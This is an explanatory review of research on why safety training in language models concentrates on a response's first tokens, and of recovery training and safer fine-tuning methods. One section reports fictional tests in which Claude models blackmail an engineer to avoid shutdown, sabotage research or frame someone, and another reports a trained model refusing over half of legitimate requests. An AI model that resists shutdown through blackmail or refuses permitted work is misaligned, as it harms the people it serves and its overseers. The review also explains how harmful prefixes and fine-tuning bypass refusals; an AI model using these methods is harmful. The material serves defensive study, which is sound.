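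### What a refusal opener does to a base model

Qi and colleagues gave models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 judge whether each answer was harmful. Most refusals opened with the same few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and an aligned version of Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

They then gave base models the first words of a refusal and had the models continue from there. The table shows how many of the answers were harmful.

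| Opener supplied | Llama-2 7B, base | Gemma 7B, base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The aligned models scored 0% and 2.1% without any supplied opener, so a few words made the base models about as safe on this test as models with full safety training. This is probably because people who begin a refusal rarely go on to help, and base models have learned this pattern from ordinary text. "I apologize" works less well without "but I cannot" because an apology alone can also introduce an answer. Refusal openers largely determine what the model does here, even though they may look like style tokens.

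Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between aligned and base models at each token of harmful answers to the same requests, to see where safety training had changed the models. The answers were written by a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

This result is easier to interpret than the similar decline Lin and colleagues found along an aligned model's own answers, because a low divergence along a harmful answer means that the aligned model continues the harmful text much as the base model would.

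### The shortcut

Qi and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting the probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ into two factors:

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x) \times p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Even if the model always completes the answer once it has begun, training can reduce the answer's probability to zero by reducing the first token's probability to zero, without changing anything after it. Such a model refuses reliably in normal use, but it still completes the harmful answer once the first token is in place.

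Ordinary training data does little to teach the model more than how to begin a refusal. People who write example refusals don't begin with harmful instructions and then break off. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model is rewarded or penalized for answers it writes itself. Once it opens nearly every answer to a harmful request with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalized for what would follow one.

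### Why later tokens learn less

Later papers tried to derive the pattern from the training objective. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) assume that after some position $t_c$, the base model gives every next token of an example answer a probability above $1 - \epsilon$, whether the answer is a refusal or harmful. Because the model already predicts these tokens, there is little to correct, and the gradient of its predictions at those positions has a length below $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ limits how strongly the logits respond to the parameters.

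Their theorem extends this argument to many training steps. It covers SFT and direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one of two given answers. If the learning rate is small enough and the relevant derivatives are bounded, predictions after $t_c$ stay close to the base model's.

Lyu and colleagues checked the assumption on 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability of the next token rose sharply after the first positions, but only to around 0.5. They describe this as a soft version of the assumption and point out that 0.5 is high for open-ended text. But at $\epsilon = 0.5$ the theorem's bound is too loose to rule anything out.

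Predictability can explain why a typical late token in a refusal gets less training than "I cannot", but not why the late tokens together have so little effect on safety. By the gradient formula in the first section, tokens with an average probability of 0.5 still get half the largest possible correction on average, and a refusal has far more late tokens than early ones. One of Llama-2's refusals in Qi and colleagues' paper is 325 tokens long.

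Another explanation is that late tokens rarely change whether an answer is harmful. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, analyzes training that minimizes

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}(y)] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{base}})$$

This is the average harm of the model's answers, weighted by $\lambda$, plus a penalty for moving away from the base model. Let $h_t$ now be the expected harm after $t$ tokens, averaged over all the ways the model might continue. When the model chooses token $t$, the earlier tokens are already fixed, and the surprises that later tokens may bring average out to zero. Only the effect of this one choice on expected harm remains, so position $t$ contributes

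$$G_t = \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y_t}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

to the gradient of average harm. If every possible next token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero. Young calls the position by which harm is settled the harm horizon, and proves that positions beyond it contribute nothing. A change there would increase the KL penalty without reducing harm. Shallow alignment is then the best solution to the stated problem, and more training on the same objective would not deepen it.

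Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, arrive at a related formula. They ask how a small change $\Delta z_t$ in the logits changes $S$, the probability that the model gives an aligned answer:

$$\Delta S \approx \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t a_t (1 - a_t)\, (\tilde\pi_t^+ - \tilde\pi_t^-)^\top \Delta z_t\Big]$$

Here $a_t$ is the probability that the answer will turn out aligned, given the text before position $t$. The next-token distributions for answers that do and don't turn out aligned are $\tilde\pi_t^+$ and $\tilde\pi_t^-$, respectively. The factor $a_t(1-a_t)$ is largest when the two outcomes are equally likely and zero when the outcome is certain.

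The opener experiment roughly shows how fast this happens. Without an opener, 68.6% of the Llama-2 base model's answers are harmful, so the factor is at most 0.22. It is at most 0.12 after "I apologize" and at most 0.02 after "I apologize, but I cannot". The true values are lower if some requests almost always get a harmful answer and others almost never do.

Huang and colleagues also point out that each term is weighted by the probability of the preceding text, which they give as a reason why early tokens matter more. But the probabilities of all possible beginnings add up to 1 at every position, so the total weight is the same at each position and only unlikely beginnings get little weight. If an aligned model starts a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts, learning to recover from that start can barely raise $S$. This makes Qi and colleagues' point about reinforcement learning more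 exact.

Young's result holds only if harm is fully determined by the horizon for every answer the model might give. Any real chance of recovery leaves a small gradient. Because all positions share parameters, training on the opener also changes later predictions, but Young shows that this side effect is unrelated to harm beyond the horizon. The theory therefore predicts that after a bad start, an aligned model's predictions will differ from the base model's, but the aligned model will be no more likely to turn back to a refusal.

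Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, attribute the pattern to token position. They argue, but don't prove, that later tokens get a weaker training signal because they depend on more of the earlier text, while early tokens influence every prediction after them. In Llama 3.1 8B, they measured a KL divergence of about 1.8 at early positions and about 0.5 at later ones.

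They also counted "base-favored tokens", which are more likely under the base model than under the aligned model, and interpreted them as signs of incomplete training. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words. This interpretation is doubtful because probabilities add up to 1, so some tokens must be more likely under the base model wherever the two models differ. If alignment made a token less likely, it had an effect there. The counts also compare a Llama 3.1 base model with an aligned Llama 3 model, so some differences may come from the change of version.

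In another, more informative experiment, Bach and colleagues lowered the logits of tokens the base model favored as the aligned model generated text, in proportion to the gap between the two models. This amplified the changes alignment had made. When a response began with four tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful answers fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Scores on eight of nine other benchmarks changed by less than two points.

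If the later changes were unrelated to harm, amplifying them should not have had this effect. Young's prediction therefore looks too strong, at least for positions soon after the opening words. But the intervention was heavy, raising the KL divergence from the base model to between 6 and 10. A low rate of harmful answers also doesn't show that the replacement answers made sense.

The concentration of refusal in the opening words may not depend on writing from left to right either. In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models, which start from a noisy version of the whole response and settle its tokens over several steps. They found refusal signals concentrated both in the early steps and at the leading positions. These models don't have to settle the first words first, so the training examples, which put the refusal at the front, probably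 contribute too.

### Training a model to recover from a bad start

Qi and colleagues tested whether they could deepen the change by giving the model suitable examples. They combined 256 harmful requests $x$ with a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$ each. The model reads the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer and learns to continue with the refusal. In half of the cases $k$ is 0, which is ordinary refusal training. In the other half it is a random number from 1 to 100. The full objective is

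$$\min_\theta\; 0.2\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + 0.8\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

The first term masks the harmful tokens. The second term trains the model on its own earlier answers $y'$ to harmless requests $x'$, so that it keeps its usual behavior.

When responses began with 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the original Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42% to 57% of cases, compared with 3% to 5% for the retrained model. The retrained model's KL divergence from the base model also increased at later token positions. Its win rate against DaVinci003 on general instructions fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%, but this comparison may not show whether the model has started refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous.

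The experiment also helps choose among the explanations. A few hundred examples taught the model to begin a refusal up to 100 tokens into an answer, which should have been much harder if the training signal at late positions were too weak. The problem seems to lie more in the data, because ordinary examples contain no late point where the model has to choose between continuing and refusing. When an example does contain one, the first word of the refusal is both surprising and decisive, so the explanations based on predictability and on harm both predict a large gradient there.

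Young proposes a related objective that penalizes the model at every position after harmful text if it doesn't produce a "recovery token" such as "Sorry". If the base model would produce one with probability $p_0$, the best solution beyond the harm horizon raises this to

$$p^* = \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{p_0}{1 - p_0} + \beta\right)$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty at that position. If $p_0$ is 1%, reaching 50% takes a $\beta$ of 4.6, and if $p_0$ is 0.01%, it takes 9.2. Recovery is therefore harder to teach where the base model almost never recovers. The formula assumes that training can set the prediction after each prefix independently, which a real network can't do exactly. The recovery tokens also include "I", which begins many sentences that aren't refusals, so the penalty rewards a sign of recovery and not recovery itself.

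Training a model to handle harmful openings doesn't fully prepare it for harmful text that appears later. Lyu and colleagues found that an answer can turn harmful even in the middle of a refusal. They compared three ways of further training Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same safety data. The table shows the rates of harmful answers after harmful passages of 25 to 100 tokens.

| Further training | Passage at the start | Passage within a refusal |
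|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75–84% | 77–86% |
| Recovery from the start | 4–21% | 18–34% |
| Recovery from any position | 7–21% | 3–6% |

The third method compared 32 positions in each refusal and selected the one where the model most strongly favored continuing the harmful text. It then trained the model to return to the refusal from that position. This reduced harmful answers within refusals without making recovery from the start much worse.

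Extra training on ordinary refusals left the model fragile, as expected if those examples never require it to recover after starting to comply. The comparison also shows that "depth" doesn't fully describe the goal, because a model can learn to write a long refusal without learning to recover.

### Putting an explicit decision first

Other researchers accept that the first tokens steer the rest of the response and try to improve those tokens. *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses conversations in which a harmful purpose emerges only over several turns. Before each reply, the model writes a short assessment of what the user intends, followed by a decision to comply or refuse.

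The researchers train this behavior with reinforcement learning. The simplest reward needs no judge, because they already know whether each training conversation is harmful. The model earns 1 if its last decision matches the known label and a reply follows, and 0 otherwise. Without the reply requirement, the model could earn the reward for harmful conversations by deciding to refuse and then writing nothing.

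| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, before | Llama-3.1-8B, after | Qwen3-8B, before | Qwen3-8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, average of five tests | 59.9% | 90.4% | 46.1% | 93.4% |
| Over-refusal, XSTest | 10.0% | 20.4% | 7.2% | 26.4% |
| Over-refusal, XSB | 30.0% | 54.4% | 15.6% | 56.8% |

Part of the safety gain comes from the format. With only an instruction to assess and decide, and no training, Llama scored 66.3% on safety and Qwen scored 71.8%. Training barely changed average scores on six general benchmarks.

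On XSB, both models ended up refusing legitimate requests more than half the time, although Ma and colleagues call the loss of helpfulness modest. The training data may be one reason. Its harmless conversations came from a general chat dataset, and if few of them contained requests that only sound dangerous, a model could get nearly the full reward by refusing everything that sounds dangerous.

One version of the method masks the reply, so the model trains only on the assessment and the decision. Ma and colleagues expect this to work because the reply depends on the decision. When they forced the decision "REFUSE", even the untrained model gave a safe reply every time. The trained tokens are again the first in the response, but here they include a written judgment about the request.

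*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to models that reason at length before answering. It gives separate rewards for an explicit safety assessment in the reasoning, the absence of harmful content, agreement between the reasoning and the answer, and useful advice in the answer. A model that writes out harmful details in its reasoning and then refuses politely would lose part of the reward.

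They also try to keep safety training from weakening other reasoning. If the safety gradient $g_s$ points against the gradient $g_r$ from ordinary reasoning tasks, they remove the conflicting part:

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\ g_s^\top g_r)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

To first order, the corrected safety update can't worsen the loss on the sampled reasoning tasks, but this guarantee holds only for small steps and covers only what those tasks measure. Sun and colleagues report better safety and less over-refusal than existing methods on models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. Their results suggest that a model can make an explicit assessment without becoming as cautious as Ma and colleagues' models did.

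### When an early change is superficial

A change at the first token can reflect a good deal of computation, because the model has already processed the entire request by then. Its opening words may express an assessment of the request that it has already computed. Chen and colleagues' output-layer experiment suggested that the base model already has much of the information needed for this assessment.

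The judgment may still rest on crude cues, such as words that often appear in harmful requests. Over-refusal tests partly check for this by using alarming words in harmless requests. A stricter test would also rephrase harmful requests in harmless-sounding language. If the opening words of the response still match the purpose of the request in both cases, the judgment rests on more than the presence of certain words.

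Even if a model judges a request correctly, that judgment may have little influence on the answer after the opening words. When the answer of a shallowly aligned model is made to begin with a few tokens of harmful text, the model often continues it, even though it would otherwise have refused the same request. In such cases, safety training has taught the model to choose an opening but not to keep checking the text that follows. It seems fair to call this superficial, even if choosing the opening requires a real understanding of the request.

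The same problem can occur one step earlier, between a written assessment and the decision that comes after it. Forcing the decision "REFUSE" shows that the reply depends on the decision, but not that the decision depends on the assessment. The request alone might determine the decision, and the model might then write an assessment to match. One could test this by changing the assessment and checking whether the decision changes too.

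Such checks matter more as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Developers may then need to inspect a model's internal activity to find out what it based its decision on.

### Which alignment training carries over to new situations

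Refusing at the first token helps only if the request itself is harmful. An agent may receive a legitimate task and face a harmful choice only while carrying it out. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional scenarios of this kind, in which a model could sabotage research, frame someone for a crime, or blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They think Claude 4 models misbehaved because their safety training consisted mostly of chats without tools, so in unfamiliar situations the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about how AI systems behave.

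Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it took the harmful option, averaged over the three kinds of scenario.

| Training data | Tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, harmful option avoided | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Similar scenarios with reasons, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
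| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Every transcript in the second row shows the model behaving well in a situation much like the test, yet training on them had only a small effect. To get the examples with reasons, the researchers gave the model instructions about values such as honesty and transparency while it wrote its answers, then removed those instructions before training. These answers more often discussed why the harmful option was wrong. The discussion appeared in the visible answer because the model's separate reasoning mode was off.

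The reasons probably caused much of the difference, because the model avoided the harmful option in both sets. But the instructions may also have changed other properties of the answers. A loss mask could separate the two influences by training one model only on the explanations and another only on the actions, with the same transcripts as context.

The advice data is less like the test, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only advises. It still matched the largest set of scenarios similar to the test with 28 times fewer tokens, and the model trained on it did best overall on a broader audit of misaligned behavior. Answer quality mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate of harmful choices was 19%.

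Training on scenarios close to the test can also make a model look safer than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefit of training on such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that such documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. Two models with identical alignment fine-tuning adopted different values when they had first been trained on documents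 about different principles.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. Training on documents about misaligned AI made a model less aligned in situations resembling the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. Neither these documents nor documents about aligned AI made much difference on more realistic tests with chats and agents. The documents, models and later training all differed from Anthropic's, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

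In a more recent assessment from Anthropic, Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues warn that Claude Opus 4.5's score of zero on their scenarios doesn't guarantee that it would behave well in untested situations.

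## Protecting safety while fine-tuning for another task

Developers often fine-tune an aligned model for a task unrelated to safety, such as summarizing conversations or writing database queries. The model may then answer harmful requests it used to refuse, even if the training data is harmless. Safety training mainly affects a model's first few output tokens, so some researchers have tried to protect those tokens. Others protect certain words wherever they occur, or change the training data.

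### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Samsum, a set of chat conversations with summaries, and on SQL Create Context, which pairs questions with database queries. The table shows how often the model gave harmful answers to their 330 harmful requests.

| Training data | Before | After 10 steps | After more than 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsum | 1.5% | 22.1% | 25.5% |
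| SQL Create Context | 1.5% | 13.6% | 14.9% |

Almost 90% of the increase came in the first ten steps. Qi and colleagues attribute this to how the answers begin. Alignment had made the model very confident that an answer to an ordinary request begins with a phrase like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the answers in these datasets start directly with the summary or the query. Suppose the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.97 and the example's first token, "SELECT", a probability of 0.001. By the gradient formula in the first section, training lowers the logit of "Sure" in proportion to 0.97 and raises that of "SELECT" in proportion to 0.999, which is almost the largest correction possible. Nearly every example produces a similar correction, so the updates add up instead of partly canceling out.

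In both datasets, the gradients were much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones. Qi and colleagues suspect that the resulting updates also disturb the model's predictions for the first words of a refusal, which occupy the same positions, and the timing supports this hypothesis. However, they trained with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's gradient, so a large gradient doesn't necessarily produce a large step. The first tokens probably influenced the direction of the early steps more than their size.

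Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples can raise the rate of harmful answers from nearly 0% to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions falls by only about 10%. They applied the output layer to the model's internal vector after each layer to see which first tokens it favored. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusing a harmful request still grew through the middle and late layers, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended higher. Supplying a fixed refusal-style opener cut the rate of harmful answers by 50% without further training, and a few safety examples also restored refusals. Fine-tuning apparently changed how the model begins its response more than it changed the model's ability to recognize harm.

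Guo and colleagues trained on the examples whose gradients conflict most with safety, those whose gradients conflict least, and a random selection, and all three damaged safety by comparable amounts. Earlier researchers had blamed a small subset of high-conflict examples, but this result would be expected if the problem lies in something most examples share, such as a missing opener.

Some harmless data does less damage. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a cleaned version of Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The average score of its answers to harmful requests rose only from 1.01 to 1.13, on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help).

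In their explanation, aligned models sometimes refuse harmless requests, so an example that answers such a request trains the model to replace a refusal with an answer, much as harmful data would. Training on data with many such requests raised the score to 2.82, although a moderation model flagged none of the examples. Openly harmful data raised it to 4.64. In another comparison, which used the same answers throughout, the score was higher when the model was initially more likely to refuse the requests.

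Developers could check for this risk by running the aligned model on their own training requests and counting refusals. But models rarely refuse to summarize a chat, so this account can't easily explain the Samsum result, and there may well be more than one cause.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proposes a slower process. Updates for an unrelated task may have almost no effect on safety at first, but the curvature of the loss gradually bends them toward directions that do affect it. This does not easily explain damage that appears within ten steps, though it could add to the damage in longer runs.

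### Limiting how far the first tokens move

To test whether protecting the opener preserves safety, Qi and colleagues designed a loss that limits how far each token's probability can rise. Let $p_t$ be the current probability of the example's token and $p_t^{\text{al}}$ the probability the aligned model gave it before fine-tuning. The loss at position $t$ is

$$\ell_t = \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log\left(1 + e^{\beta_t \Delta_t}\right), \qquad \Delta_t = \log p_t^{\text{al}} - \log p_t$$

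The constant $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the limit at each position. When $\beta_t$ is very small, the loss behaves like the ordinary loss, $-\log p_t$. When it is very large, the loss approaches $2\max(\Delta_t, 0)$, which is zero if the token is at least as likely as before.

The derivative of $\log(1 + e^{\beta_t \Delta_t})$ with respect to $\Delta_t$ is $\beta_t\,\sigma(\beta_t \Delta_t)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The factor $\beta_t$ cancels, and the aligned model's probability is fixed, so the gradient is

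$$\nabla \ell_t = w_t\, \nabla(-\log p_t), \qquad w_t = 2\sigma\big(\beta_t(\log p_t^{\text{al}} - \log p_t)\big) = \frac{2}{1 + (p_t / p_t^{\text{al}})^{\beta_t}}$$

This is the gradient of ordinary SFT multiplied by a token weight that changes during training. If a token's probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.10, the weight is about 0.02 with $\beta_t = 2$ and 0.89 with $\beta_t = 0.1$. Qi and colleagues used three settings:

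| Token | $\beta_t$ | Weight if unchanged | If 10 times as likely | If 100 times as likely | If a tenth as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 1.52 |
| Second to fifth | 2 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 1.98 |
| Later | 0.1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 1.11 |

The milder setting for the first token presumably lets the model learn a new opening, such as "SELECT". After that token, the aligned model may already predict the next few tokens fairly well, so a strict limit on them does little to hinder learning the new task.

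A mask for unlikely tokens depends only on a token's current probability, whereas this weight depends on how far that probability has moved. But the weight applies only to tokens in the training examples, so it doesn't directly control the probability of "I cannot" after a harmful request. Any protection of refusals comes from smaller changes to the parameters that all predictions share.

### The effect of a slow start

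All weights equal 1 at the start of training, so the loss offers no protection during the first step. Qi and colleagues therefore added a warmup, which gradually increases the learning rate over the first ten steps. Their main comparison is between ordinary SFT without a warmup and the constrained loss with one. The next table separates the effects of the two changes on Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers.

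| Training data | SFT | SFT with warmup | Constrained loss | Constrained loss with warmup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsum | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| Harmful answers | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |

In the main comparison, the rate falls from 23.4% to 3.2% on Samsum and from 15.4% to 3.2% on SQL. Task scores, which measure word overlap with reference answers, fall only from 51.7 to 50.1 on Samsum and from 99.1 to 98.5 on SQL. On GSM8K, the rate falls from 3.3% to 2.0%, a difference of about four requests out of 330, while accuracy falls from 41.7% to 37.4%, losing about a quarter of the gain from fine-tuning.

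With harmless data, however, the warmup alone provides nearly all of this protection, and GSM8K accuracy stays at 41.6%. Qi and colleagues conclude that most of the safety improvement comes from the constrained loss, but their results support this only for harmful data.

The warmup result also confirms that the early steps cause most of the damage to safety. It doesn't show that the first tokens are responsible, because a lower learning rate slows learning at every position. One could test whether they are by masking the first five tokens of each answer for the first ten steps and comparing the result with masking five later tokens.

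Gemma 7B lost little safety even without the constrained loss. Its rate of harmful answers was 1.8% before training and between 2.0% and 2.9% after ordinary SFT on the three harmless datasets. The constrained loss changed these rates by at most 1.2 percentage points, and the rate on Samsum was slightly higher with it. Qi and colleagues trained Gemma with a quarter of Llama's learning rate, which may partly explain the difference between the two models.

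The position-dependent settings matter for task performance. With $\beta_t = 2$ at every position, GSM8K accuracy fell to 2.1%. With $\beta_t = 0.1$ everywhere, the model learned the tasks, but training on harmful data raised the rate of harmful answers to 86.2%.

Better safety training before fine-tuning also helps. Qi and colleagues trained a version of Llama-2 to recover when its answer starts out harmful. After ordinary SFT without a warmup, this model gave harmful answers in 2.1% of cases when the training data was Samsum and 3.8% when it was SQL. After training on harmful data, the rate was still 55.2%.

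### Protecting a list of words

Instead of protecting positions, developers can protect the words that models use to refuse. PACT, a method from Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, finds these words by comparing an aligned model with its base model. The aligned model first answers a set of harmful questions. Both models then read its answers, and for every item $v$ in the vocabulary, the method averages the difference in probability over all positions:

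$$d(v) = \mathbb{E}\big[p_{\text{aligned}}(v) - p_{\text{base}}(v)\big]$$

The 50 items with the highest values form the protected set $S$, which has to be built separately for each model. For Qwen2.5-7B, the top ten include "I", "'m", "cannot", "provide" and "assistant", but also a comma, "or" and "but".

To check whether these tokens matter, Wang, Shi and colleagues raised the tokens' logits in the base model by 5 at every position. The rate of harmful answers fell from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising the logits of 50 random tokens instead gave a rate of 35.0%. Adding 5 multiplies each token's odds relative to unprotected tokens by almost 150, so some of the answers may have been broken text instead of refusals.

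During fine-tuning, PACT adds a KL divergence to the ordinary loss, with a weight of 3. At each position of an answer, it compares the fine-tuned model's distribution over the protected tokens with a reference distribution $q_t$:

$$D_t = \sum_{v \in S} q_t(v) \log \frac{q_t(v)}{p_t(v)}, \qquad q_t(v) \propto d(v)\, p_t^{\text{al}}(v)$$

The factor $d(v)$ gives more weight to the most characteristic words. It also makes the penalty nonzero for the original aligned model, and the penalty pushes the model to favor these words more than it did before. This may be why PACT sometimes makes a model safer than it was originally.

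The description suggests that both distributions add up to 1 within the set of 50 tokens. If so, the penalty compares only the tokens' relative probabilities, and all 50 could become a hundred times less likely without increasing it. In practice, the protected tokens' logits fell much less with PACT than with ordinary SFT.

The reference distribution needs a further correction when the training data may be harmful. Given the beginning of a harmful answer, an aligned model often assigns high probability to more harmful text, so it is a poor guide to refusing. PACT therefore mixes the aligned model's predictions with those it makes without the user's request. The share of these request-free predictions depends on how widely probability spreads over the protected tokens. By the method's formula, this share is between about 27% and 73% at the start of an answer and shrinks later. PACT therefore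 also depends on position, although its list of protected tokens applies at every position.

Most tests mix 4,500 task examples with 500 harmful ones. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AG News, a task of sorting news stories by topic. The harmful rates come from HarmBench, one of three safety benchmarks in the study. Safe LoRA and AsFT restrict the direction of weight updates.

| Method | Accuracy, harmless data | Harmful rate, harmless data | Accuracy, 10% harmful data | Harmful rate, 10% harmful data |
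|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 83.2 | 7.0% | 83.2 | 7.0% |
| Ordinary SFT | 90.9 | 8.0% | 89.9 | 95.0% |
| Constrained loss | 90.2 | 7.5% | 89.3 | 45.5% |
| Safe LoRA | 89.2 | 8.0% | 91.1 | 95.0% |
| AsFT | 91.3 | 9.0% | 89.1 | 70.5% |
| PACT | 88.6 | 6.0% | 89.1 | 13.5% |

With 10% harmful data, PACT was clearly the safest of the fine-tuned models. With harmless data, ordinary SFT hardly weakened safety, and PACT improved it only slightly while lowering accuracy by 2.3 points.

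The gap between PACT and the constrained loss was larger on GSM8K with 10% harmful data. The constrained model's accuracy was 56.0%, slightly below its level before fine-tuning, and its harmful rate was 80.0%. PACT's accuracy was 80.9% and its harmful rate was 29.5%. If the constrained runs left out the warmup, that method can do better than it did here. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the constrained model was slightly more accurate than PACT (77.6% against 75.8%), but it gave harmful answers in 78.5% of cases, while PACT gave none.

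The choice of 50 tokens contributes less than the paper's title suggests. Wang, Shi and colleagues added the components of PACT one at a time, again on AG News with 10% harmful data. A penalty on the entire vocabulary left the HarmBench rate at 73.0%. Limiting it to the 50 tokens lowered the rate to 69.0%, weighting them by $d(v)$ lowered it to 51.5%, and adding the predictions made without the request lowered it to 10.5%. None of these runs combined the last correction with the full vocabulary, so the 50 tokens may not be essential. Results were fairly stable for lists of 50 to 1,600 tokens. PACT takes 1.6 times as long as ordinary SFT and uses 1.8 times as much memory.

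*Guardrails in Logit Space* (Bach and Tran, 2026) uses a simpler method that needs no comparison with a base model. It penalizes the squared change in the logits of a few common refusal words, such as "I" and "cannot", at every position. After training on Alpaca with a rank-16 LoRA adapter, Llama-2 gave harmful answers in 23.7% of cases without the penalty, 2.9% with the penalty on "I", and 3.4% with the penalty on "cannot".

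"I" works as well as "cannot", which is surprising because "I" also begins many helpful sentences. The penalty also prevented much of the loss in commonsense accuracy that ordinary training with larger adapters caused. Both results suggest that the penalty may work partly by limiting how much fine-tuning changes the model overall. If an unrelated common word protected the model equally well, refusal words would have no special role. Bach and Tran think that constraints on tokens may not be enough for comprehensive safety.

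### Safety examples in the style of the training data

A third approach leaves the loss unchanged and adds safety examples. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) argue that these examples should match the style of the fine-tuning data.

They first split each of 2,134 harmful requests from seven benchmarks into a topic and a style pattern, such as "create a list of". When they tested 36 models with and without the patterns, 32 gave harmful answers more often with them. The comparison doesn't fully isolate style, because removing "create a list of" also removes the instruction. The remaining text only names a dangerous topic, so a model may respond with a definition. However, the effect also appeared in a separate experiment with artificial style patterns.

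Their fine-tuning experiments are better evidence. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 harmless examples and varied only the requested style and the matching answers. Training on lists or poems made the model less safe, especially when harmful requests asked for the same style. Mixing in examples without the style reduced the effect. Whether the style pattern came at the beginning or end of the request made little difference.

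A possible explanation is that training on harmless lists makes the model more likely to begin an answer the way those lists begin, and an answer that complies with a harmful request for a list would begin the same way. Ordinary safety examples may not correct this if none of them includes a request for a list.

Xiao and colleagues' method, SafeStyle, adds 50 safety examples to the training data and rewrites the requests in those examples to match the data's style. They used 50 for datasets of about 10,000 to 52,000 examples. If a dataset contains many styles, GPT-4o extracts common patterns and works them into the safety examples. The next table shows how each method changed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rate of harmful answers and its win rate against GPT-4o on harmless requests in the trained style. Changes are in percentage points relative to the model before fine-tuning.

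| Protection | Harmful, lists | Harmful, poems | Harmful, legal | Win rate, lists | Win rate, poems | Win rate, legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +28.0 | +39.4 | +56.7 | +8.6 | +16.8 | +19.7 |
| Safety examples in original styles | −3.2 | +16.6 | +9.6 | +7.8 | +16.9 | +17.3 |
| Constrained loss | +0.5 | +0.6 | −6.5 | +2.9 | +12.2 | +14.2 |
| SafeStyle | −3.6 | −1.5 | −8.6 | +7.0 | +16.6 | +16.4 |

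Matching the style makes a large difference for poems and legal documents and almost none for lists. The constrained loss also preserves safety in all three cases, but the model learns less of the new style. This is expected because the loss restricts the first tokens, where an answer's style often shows. The shortfall was larger for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on legal documents, where the win rate rose by 11.5 points with the constrained loss and 29.7 with SafeStyle.

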